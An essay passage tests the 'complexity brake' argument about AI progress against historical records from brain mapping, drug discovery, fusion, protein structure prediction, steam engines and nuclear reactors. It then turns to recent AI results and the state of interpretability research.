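Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years. Grace (2020) counted ten events that caused clear jumps of more than a century and another five that caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. The 1858 telegraph cable produced a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Chess programs, particle accelerators and telecommunications capacity showed no jumps of even ten years.

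Large jumps are probably rarer in other technologies, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even in this selection, clear jumps of more than a century made up only 14% of progress on average. The size of a jump also depends on the expected growth curve. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been growing hyperbolically.

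Some jumps start a faster trend, but the new trend may not last. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards, but the faster rate lasted only 20 years.

### What the successes have in common

Researchers in chips, sequencing and linear programming all had a fixed goal, one number to improve and many rival ways to improve it. Scientists knew roughly how many letters the genome had, so they could say what share they had read. Chip buyers could compare speed and price, and anyone could time two programs on the same planning problem. These measurements made it easy to see which method was winning and to drop the others.

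Competition between methods can produce progress even when no individual method improves. Koch and colleagues found that individual linear programming algorithms had often not become faster, but that the best choice today was faster than the best choice twenty years earlier. For whole-number problems, the fastest commercial program was sometimes 1,000 times faster than the slowest, and which program was fastest depended on the problem. According to Bixby, the version of the simplex algorithm in Grötschel's example is now rarely the fastest.

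Nuclear power shows that these conditions are not enough. Engineers could measure its cost per kilowatt-hour and tried several types of reactor, yet the cost in the United States rose two- or threefold. This was partly because the goal changed. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money. Reactors also take years to build, while a solar factory makes many thousands of panels a day, so nuclear engineers get far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

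Brain science has no agreed numerical measure of progress, so no one could use Kurzweil's genome calculation to predict when scientists will understand the brain.

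## Historical record: brain science, cancer drugs and fusion

Allen and Greaves picked neuroscience, cancer research and nuclear fusion because progress in them had been slow, so these examples cannot show how common the complexity brake is. But their histories show why progress was slow, and the reasons differ a lot between fields.

### Three discoveries about the brain

According to AI Impacts, the essay's examples of irregular progress were the discoveries of cortical columns, long-term potentiation and neuroplasticity.

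In 1957 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle reported that when he pushed an electrode straight down into a cat's cortex, nearly all the neurons along its path responded to the same kind of stimulus and seemed to work together as a column. In 1966 Terje Lømo noticed in rabbits that a short burst of rapid electrical pulses strengthened the connections between neurons for hours. He and Tim Bliss published a full account of this effect, long-term potentiation, in 1973. It is still the leading explanation of how the brain stores memories. Until the 1980s, many neuroscientists thought the adult cortex lacked neuroplasticity, the ability to reorganise itself. Then Michael Merzenich and colleagues cut a nerve in monkeys' hands and found that the area of cortex it had served began to respond to other parts of the hand.

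Nobody could have predicted these dates, but three discoveries are far too few to show whether the gaps between them were growing. Later work on the same topics is better evidence for the brake. Long-term potentiation looked at first like one process, but by 1999 Joshua Sanes and Jeff Lichtman had listed more than 100 molecules that researchers had linked to it. It also seemed that anyone who understood one cortical column might understand the whole cortex, and Kurzweil's argument about repeated modules relies on a similar hope. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether a column has any function as a unit.

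### From 302 neurons to a cubic millimetre of cortex

Progress in mapping the brain is much easier to measure than progress in understanding it. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice.

| Year | Tissue | Neurons mapped |
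|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 302 |
| 2020 | Part of an adult fruit fly's brain | 25,000 |
| 2024 | Whole brain of a female fly | 139,255 |
| 2025 | A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | About 120,000 |
| 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of a male fly | 166,000 |

The largest map doubled in size about every five years between 1986 and 2020, and then every 1.6 years until 2024. The 2020 figure comes from *Mapping the mind of a fly* (Pipkin, 2020), the 2024 figure from *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, and the 2026 figure from *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

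Better computers explain much of this acceleration. Gerry Rubin, a biologist who was a student in the laboratory that mapped the worm, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the laboratory's computer was far too weak for the job. So his colleagues traced the neurons on photographic prints with coloured pens, and the project took 15 years. AI now does most of the tracing. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish.

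In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, called it impossible to obtain both the wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain and a record of all its neurons firing. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to providing both. They recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing them. The resulting map contains half a billion synapses, but people have checked only a small part of it for errors.

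At $100 per neuron, mapping a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion. Mapping a human brain would cost over $8 trillion. Both figures are probably too low, because mammal neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of young fish. But the costs would fall quickly if the recent trend continued.

The neurologist Steven Novella argued in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that such trends are misleading. He wrote that the last 10% of the genome was as hard to read as the first 10%, while the brain gets more complex the deeper researchers go. He was wrong about the genome, whose last gaps took the longest to fill, but his distinction applies well to mapping the brain and understanding it. Mapping each additional neuron now costs less than mapping the last, but it is much less clear that the cost of each new insight is also falling.

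### What the worm's map can predict

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of how much a wiring diagram explains, because researchers have had its diagram for 40 years. In 2011, the year of Allen and Greaves's essay, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* suggested that wiring diagrams were probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

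Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this directly. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 live worms and recorded how other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all the pairs in the worm's head. They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram and standard assumptions about how neurons behave.

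Large predicted responses tended to go with larger measured ones, but overall the predictions were poor. Randi and colleagues scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average response. The score was below 0, and it remained poor even when they adjusted the strength of every connection to fit the measurements.

One reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with, which a wiring diagram leaves out. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the predictions were somewhat better. Some of the errors may also come from the standard assumptions about neurons, so the test doesn't isolate how much the wiring explains.

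Attempts to simulate the worm have advanced slowly too. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl but cannot yet search for food or learn. BAAIWorm, a 2024 simulation, moves towards food in a realistic zigzag, but it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its makers could check just five of those against electrical recordings. In October 2026, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* still listed incomplete biological data as one of the central barriers to simulating nervous systems.

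Another approach is to learn from recordings of neural activity instead of mapping the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neural networks that were trained on recordings from 284 worms and can predict activity about 20 steps ahead, with each step lasting 0.7 seconds. The networks would need roughly 30 times as much data to reach 180 steps, or about two minutes. Each doubling of the forecast's length would therefore take about three times as much data. This is one of the few numerical estimates of the complexity brake in brain science, although it is an extrapolation, and data could become cheaper to collect.

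Research on the fly has been more encouraging. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons and connected it to a simulated body. They didn't train the network or tune its settings, yet the virtual fly steered around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached only 18%.

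This is strong evidence that a wiring diagram holds a lot of information about behaviour. But the researchers wrote the rules that turned nerve signals into steps, so the experiment mainly tested steering. Only seven of 15 pathways with a known role passed their tests outside the body. A smell also activated 68% of the cells in one part of the network, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers reduced one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength.

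The worm may also be harder to predict than its size suggests. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses that fly and mammal neurons use, and it relies heavily on signalling outside synapses. Poor results with the worm are therefore a weak guide to larger brains.

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, identify a more general obstacle. The cost of mapping falls exponentially, but the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years, because recording requires a living brain, while mapping uses dead tissue that researchers can divide among many microscopes. Kording and colleagues want to train AI to infer how a synapse behaves from its structure and molecules. This would require large datasets of synapses that have been both recorded and mapped, and those don't exist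 yet.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience that he could simulate a human brain within ten years (*The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, 2019). The European Commission launched his Human Brain Project in 2013. The project aimed to simulate a human brain by 2023, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*.

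Markram argued that supercomputers had made the plan feasible, and expected them to reach a billion billion calculations per second by 2018. The first machine to officially reach this speed did so in 2022, four years later than he expected but a year before the project's deadline. Engineers have since run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons are highly simplified and nobody knows the brain's real wiring. The biological knowledge the plan needed was much further behind than the hardware, which is the problem Allen and Greaves had warned about.

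The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It did produce shared computing tools for neuroscientists and a detailed three-dimensional brain atlas, which the European Commission presents as its main result. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts more than 3,000 publications. The rate rose from about 12 a month in the first phase to about 29 a month in the last, so progress measured by publications sped up.

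The Human Brain Project was an imperfect test of Markram's forecast. It received €607 million of the €1 billion it had expected, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. After hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its plans in 2014, it changed its leadership and dropped the simulation as its central goal. More money would probably not have saved the original plan, since there is still no faithful simulation of even the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons have been completely mapped.

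### Eroom's law and cancer

Drug research has a much longer numerical record. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold in 60 years. They called the trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

Over the same period, the industry's chemists became able to make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Kurzweil's mechanism worked for these tools, but the improvements did not produce cheaper drugs.

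Part of the decline comes from rising pay. Eroom's law implies a 17-fold fall between 1970 and 2007. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for wages and still found an 11-fold fall in what each researcher achieved over that period.

Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to beat all the successful old ones, which become cheap once their patents expire. They compared this to a music industry in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles' and the Beatles' songs were free.
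- Regulators became stricter after each safety scandal. Since 1962, for example, American companies have had to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe.
- Companies with high profits hired more people and spent more money than they needed.
- The industry put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, although a drug that works on an isolated protein often fails in a patient.

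Only the last of these is close to the complexity brake, because it concerns how poorly researchers understand the body. Competition from old drugs also makes each step harder, but it would even if biology were simple. Stricter rules and wasteful spending have nothing to do with how difficult the science is.

The trend changed around 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs that year and 59 in 2018, while spending grew much more slowly. Scannell and other researchers concluded in 2020 that Eroom's law had broken. They partly credited genetics, which helps companies target proteins that actually contribute to a disease. Companies also turned to rare diseases and cancers, for which regulators accept smaller trials. More than half of the drugs approved in 2018 were for rare diseases, so the rise in approvals probably overstates the increase in patients helped.

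Cancer is an example of a general problem that splits into many special ones. Chronic myeloid leukaemia usually results from a single abnormal enzyme. Researchers found the damaged chromosome behind it in 1960. The drug imatinib, introduced in 2001, blocks the enzyme, and most patients now survive for many years with a disease that used to be deadly. Most other cancers have several important mutations, which differ between patients and change over time. Researchers have had to find separate drugs for many of these mutations, and tumours often become resistant.

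But a general idea can also replace many specialised ones. In March 2011, seven months before Allen and Greaves published their essay, American regulators approved ipilimumab, which blocks a natural restraint on the immune system that protects tumours from attack. Patients with advanced melanoma used to live less than a year on average. In a large trial that combined ipilimumab with a similar drug, half the patients lived about six years or more. Drugs of this type now treat more than a dozen kinds of cancer, though many patients still don't respond.

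AI has begun to speed up the search for drugs, but not the trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months. In an early trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The first patient in a larger Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then have lasted about 11 years, so even instant drug design would have shortened it by only about 14%.

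### Fusion's triple product

Fusion reactors heat two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, until their nuclei merge and release energy. For the reaction to sustain itself, the hot gas, or plasma, has to heat itself at least as fast as it loses heat. In each cubic metre of plasma:

heating ∝ n²T²

heat loss = 3nT/τ

Here *n* is the density of nuclei, *T* is the temperature and τ is the confinement time, which measures how well the plasma keeps its heat. The formula for heating is a good approximation between about 100 and 200 million degrees. Setting heating equal to heat loss and dividing both sides by nT leaves a condition on the product of all three quantities:

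nTτ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Physicists multiply a plasma's density (n), its temperature (T) and a measure of how long it holds its heat (τ) to get the triple product, nTτ. At a given temperature, a plasma that is twice as dense can therefore reach the same triple product while holding its heat for half as long. The temperature is given in keV, and one keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

Between the late 1960s and 1996, the best triple product rose more than 10,000-fold, doubling about every two years, as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Most of the gains came from tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the plasma with magnets. In 1996 the Japanese tokamak JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10²¹. Its plasma was hotter than the ideal, which raises the triple product needed for a self-sustaining plasma, but two or three more doublings would have been enough. If the trend had continued,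 that would have happened shortly after 2000.

No tokamak beat that record for the next quarter of a century. Physicists knew how to make progress, because larger plasmas keep their heat longer, but they needed a much larger machine. In 2006, governments signed the agreement to build one, ITER, in France, and planned to switch it on in 2016. Its cost has since risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and under the 2024 schedule it will not run on deuterium and tritium fuel until 2039.

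Fusion therefore stalled mainly because of engineering, money and international politics. Each step had become far more expensive, as the complexity brake predicts, but not because physicists needed ever more specialised theories. The United States also cut its fusion budget by more than half in real terms between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, which would have slowed progress even if the next step had been no harder than the last.

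Progress later resumed by other routes. The National Ignition Facility in California compresses tiny fuel capsules with lasers, and its managers had hoped that by 2012 the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered. They succeeded in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules, and they reached 8.6 megajoules in 2025. The advance was sudden because a plasma that starts to heat itself amplifies every small improvement. A shot in August 2021 had released about eight times as much energy as the best one from a few months earlier. The lasers still draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot.

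Newer magnets may help tokamaks too. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times as much power. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a magnet made from a newer kind of superconductor, and it designed a tokamak much smaller than ITER around it. Kurzweil expects this kind of help from advances in other fields, but the test came 35 years after physicists discovered the first such superconductors in 1986.

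### Protein structure: slow progress, then a jump

For decades, protein structure prediction looked like another good example of the brake. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose sequence largely determines the shape it folds into. Working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists wanted to calculate it from the sequence.

Researchers who predict protein shapes have tested their methods every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, and score the predictions from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids are close to the right place. For the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020, when its predictions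 for many proteins were about as accurate as experimental results.

While the scores stayed flat for ten years, the public database of protein structures that biologists had been building since 1971 grew from about 40,000 structures to 125,000. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 of them. It also compared related proteins from many species, because amino acids that tend to mutate together are often neighbours in the folded shape. Kording and colleagues consider the large, standardised dataset and the contest decisive, and think the type of model mattered less. This may undervalue the model, since every other team could use the same public data in 2020 and none came close to AlphaFold's accuracy.

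AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shape of a single, stable protein. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But these predictions do not show how a chain of amino acids folds into its shape, often within a fraction of a second. AlphaFold produced confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches have no fixed shape. Biologists also cannot determine from a protein's shape alone what the protein does in a cell or whether blocking it will cure a disease.

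Speech recognition took a similar course. In 2010 Novella used it as an example of diminishing returns, with each small gain in accuracy much harder than the last. By 2017 neural networks trained on large collections of recordings made about as few mistakes as professional transcribers on a standard test. In both cases, extrapolating from the slow years would have failed to predict the jump in performance.

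### Which parts of the brake hold up

The three claims that make up the complexity brake fare very differently across these fields.

| Field | Breakthroughs come irregularly | Each step takes more effort | Theory fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the brain | No | No, the cost per neuron fell | Not tested |
| Explaining the brain | Yes | Probably, but hardly anyone has measured it | Yes |
| Cancer and other drugs | Yes | Yes until about 2010, partly because of competition and regulation | Often, but some new treatments work across many cancers |
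| Fusion | Not for tokamaks before 1996; yes for lasers | Yes, mainly because of the cost of machines | No |
| Protein structure | Yes | Not once enough data and a better model existed | No |

The claim that breakthroughs come irregularly has the widest support. Numbers from drug development and fusion give good support to the claim that progress takes increasing effort, but much of the extra effort in those fields went into trials and machines rather than into understanding. The best evidence that understanding itself gets harder comes from research on the brain and cancer, where what looked like one phenomenon repeatedly turned out to be many.

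## Whether building intelligence requires a theory of it

Slow progress in understanding the brain delays AI only if engineers need that understanding to build it. Allen and Greaves thought they did, writing in a passage reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* that sufficiently advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding" of the foundations of human cognition, and that scientists had barely begun to acquire it.

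This premise has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, nobody can build human-level software without a deep theory of cognition. In the weak form, engineers can make some progress by trial and error, but they stall before human level without a theory. A human-level AI that nobody understood would refute both forms. An AI that does a lot but falls short of human level is some evidence against the strong form but is consistent with the weak form.

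Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, immediately disputed the premise, arguing, much as Hanson did, that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Brain emulation has progressed slowly since then, but Cannon's general point doesn't depend on it. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any theory, so the strong form of the premise can only be a claim about what people can build in a reasonable time, not a truth about intelligence in general.

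### Steam engines and nuclear reactors

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. In the meantime, engineers improved the engine by measuring it. In 1769 a typical Newcomen engine raised about 5.5 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal. John Smeaton adjusted the proportions of the parts and reached 9.5 million. James Watt noticed that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after every stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel and reached about 20 million. By 1850, engines in Cornish mines averaged about 60 million, 11 times as much as in 1769.

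Those Cornish engines still turned only about 6% of the coal's energy into work. Carnot's theory, in its modern form, sets the limit:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

With temperatures measured from absolute zero, the efficiency limit for steam at 180°C and a condenser at 30°C is 1 − 303/453, or 33%. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory in the 1890s and designed an engine that reached about 26% efficiency in 1897. So engineers without a theory built a useful machine and improved it for more than a century, and theory later helped them do much better.

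Nuclear reactors came about in the opposite order, with the theory before the machine. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms split, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. Physicists then worked out what a chain reaction would need. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. Each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago reached a *k* of about 1.0006 with the first reactor.

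It is hard to imagine someone developing nuclear power without a theory of it, the way Newcomen developed the steam engine. Suppose each neutron in a pile produces an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is 0.9, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 neutrons, and if *k* is 0.99, to 100. Either way the pile gives off practically no useful power, so a tinkerer would see no reason to continue. Fermi's team learned a lot from about 30 smaller piles, but only because they knew from theory to measure *k*.

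For AI, the important difference between a steam engine and a reactor is whether a poor version works a little. A bad steam engine pumps some water, and its owner can tell when a change makes it pump more, but a reactor that is 99% right does almost nothing. Allen and Greaves's premise is plausible if intelligence is like a reactor and does almost nothing until all the parts are in place.

### What changes when a system learns

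In the early decades of AI, programmers mostly tried to write explicit rules for intelligent thinking. To build a medical program, they asked doctors how they made diagnoses and turned the answers into rules. They needed at least a rough theory of the thinking they wanted to reproduce, so the premise that building intelligence requires a theory of it described their work fairly well.

Developers of a neural network write something else. They choose an arrangement of simple calculations with billions of adjustable numbers, a collection of examples, and a measure of error called the loss. Then they repeat one step an enormous number of times:

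θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for all the adjustable numbers and *L* for the loss. ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. Each repetition moves the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

For a language model, the basic loss is the average of −ln p, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Raising the probability of the right word from 10% to 11% lowers the loss from 2.30 to 2.21. Small improvements can therefore be measured even in a very bad model, which makes building an AI much more like improving a steam engine than like building a reactor.

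Nothing in this procedure refers to grammar, arithmetic or other people's beliefs, so a trained network that can handle them has acquired the necessary structure in training. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this in a case small enough to check completely. They trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. When they examined it, they found that it turned the numbers into angles and used trigonometric identities to combine them, a method nobody had programmed or suggested.

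Researchers often say that AI systems are "grown, not built", as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* puts it. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the resulting lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* offers the steam engine as a counterexample, and it is a fairly good one. But Amodei is partly right, because AI developers can look up every number in a network and still not know what most of them do. Although Watt didn't know what heat was, he knew what every valve in his engine was for, because somebody had put it there for a reason.

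Developers do have some theory, but it is mainly about training. Scaling laws, for example, are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. According to Genewein and colleagues, these laws have predicted the effect of more computation very well over limited ranges, though some simple versions break down. The laws are closer to Smeaton's measurements than to Carnot's theory. A developer can use them to decide how large a model to train without knowing how it will think.

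### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), turned this into a general claim about AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that use more computation had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge.

In each of his examples, building in knowledge helped at first and then held researchers back, because it made their programs more complicated and less able to use the faster computers that arrived later. Chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, programs that used search and self-play overtook Go programs built on human knowledge. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated programs that contained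 knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

Sutton agrees with Allen and Greaves that the mind is complex, calling its contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex". They concluded that AI would have to wait for science to understand this complexity, but he concluded that researchers should stop trying to describe it and build systems that can discover it for themselves. His advice depends on computation getting cheaper, which is the part of Kurzweil's argument with the best record.

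Sutton's lesson simplifies the history a little. Kasparov's opponent, IBM's Deep Blue, also judged positions using thousands of features that its engineers had tuned with a grandmaster's help. Sutton concedes that vision networks have some built-in assumptions, such as that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture. He also chose fields where he already knew which approach had won. But it would be hard to find a comparable list of fields where hand-written knowledge won in the end.

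Large language models seemed to confirm the bitter lesson, since the same general method produced better systems when developers gave it more computation and data. Anna Rogers disagrees in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts). A chess program can generate as many games as it needs using only computation, but people had to write the texts that a language model learns from. On this view, human knowledge moved from the program into the training data. AlphaFold likewise learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining.

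Sutton also has doubts about language models. In a 2025 interview that Rogers quotes, he said they are a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether systems that learn from their own experience would replace them.

This matters less for the premise than for Sutton's lesson. The training data contains examples of intelligent work by writers, programmers and mathematicians, hardly any of whom had a theory of how they did it. Learning from these examples relies on a great deal of human knowledge, but it doesn't require the scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves had in mind.

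### What AI could do by late 2026

Neuroscientists still have no theory of cognition, and developers brought AI to its current level without one. AI's successes are therefore evidence against the premise that building intelligence requires such a theory.

The most striking successes are in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain points of a function closely connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the points. The model generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 copies of itself and raised the figure to more than 66%. Anthropic reported this partial result in August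 2026.

In September, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. A computer checked every step of the proof. In October, OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer also checked that proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days.

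Human mathematicians had done some of the preparatory work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, for example, had developed a way to make fluid equations break down under a rough force. But the training data could not have contained the finished proofs, because they did not exist yet.

Gusev and Bernal Neira wanted to know whether AI agents could do ordinary research too. They gave groups of commercially available agents a topic, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers estimated a full review would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. This is encouraging, but the evidence is incomplete because they had not checked the rest and did not yet know how much of the work was new.

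Mathematics is a favourable subject for AI because a computer can check a proof. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on messier projects that clients had paid human freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

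The rise from one project in 40 to about two in five took 13 months, and no breakthrough in cognitive science explains it. The strong form can now hold only for the last stretch before human level, and its defenders would have to explain why theory suddenly becomes indispensable there. The weak form is easier to defend, because progress can look like this just before it stalls. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professionals on 59% of the projects, and two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 21%.

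### Networks that nobody can fully explain

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have been trying to supply the missing understanding. Astral Codex Ten describes how they first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats, and found that most neurons didn't. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 together stand for "cat" while 1 and 3 together stand for "chair", a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. By 2025 this account had become less clear too. Different teams got different maps of the same network, and a combination that supposedly stood for "God" also responded to text with no religious content.

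Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more practical problems (Smith et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of those mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate a network's internal activity into text work better. Anthropic already uses some of them for monitoring, though not as its main line of defence.

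Lindsey also gives a reason to expect models to become harder to explain. Developers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes while it works. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing its reasoning down, so developers learn less from the notes.

These difficulties are good evidence for the complexity brake as a claim about understanding. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can record every neuron, read the exact strength of every connection, change any of them and repeat the experiment as often as they like. If they still can't give a full account, poor instruments are not the only reason brains are hard to understand.

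Some evidence points the other way. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, recently argued that researchers had misread the early results and that networks are much tidier than they thought. In a preliminary check of one language model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. A pole is a neuron's activity in one direction, positive or negative. Some AI researchers greeted this as a historic breakthrough, while several specialists thought it was merely solid work. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, takes a position between the two. Even if the estimate is right and researchers learn what each neuron mainly responds to, they still have to find out how billions of connections turn those responses into an answer.

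Mathematicians have encountered the same gap between performance and understanding. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, according to the text reproduced in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). But they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which takes time and develops through contact between people, as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports.

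In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. He expects mathematicians to work together in much the same way to interpret what AI produces.

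Nguyen may well be right about how mathematics will adapt, but he concedes that the understanding comes later. A proof can come years before a good explanation of why the theorem is true. Similarly, human-level AI could arrive long before anyone has a theory of intelligence, so forecasters have to decide which of the two they are predicting.

### Specialised work comes back as training data

Someone who still believes in the complexity brake could reasonably reply that progress may still demand more and more specialised knowledge, as Allen and Greaves expected. AI companies may be meeting that demand by paying to produce specialised training data for one field after another.

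In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for AI. One environment teaches a model to use a web browser, and another teaches it to build financial models in Excel. He finds it odd that people who think human-level AI is close are so enthusiastic about this, because an AI that learned as people do would learn such things on the job, as a new employee does.

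Rogers similarly complains that developers now choose training data to improve scores on particular tests, which reminds her of the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. This works for common cases, but language has a "long tail" of rare ones, and developers don't know which they have missed.

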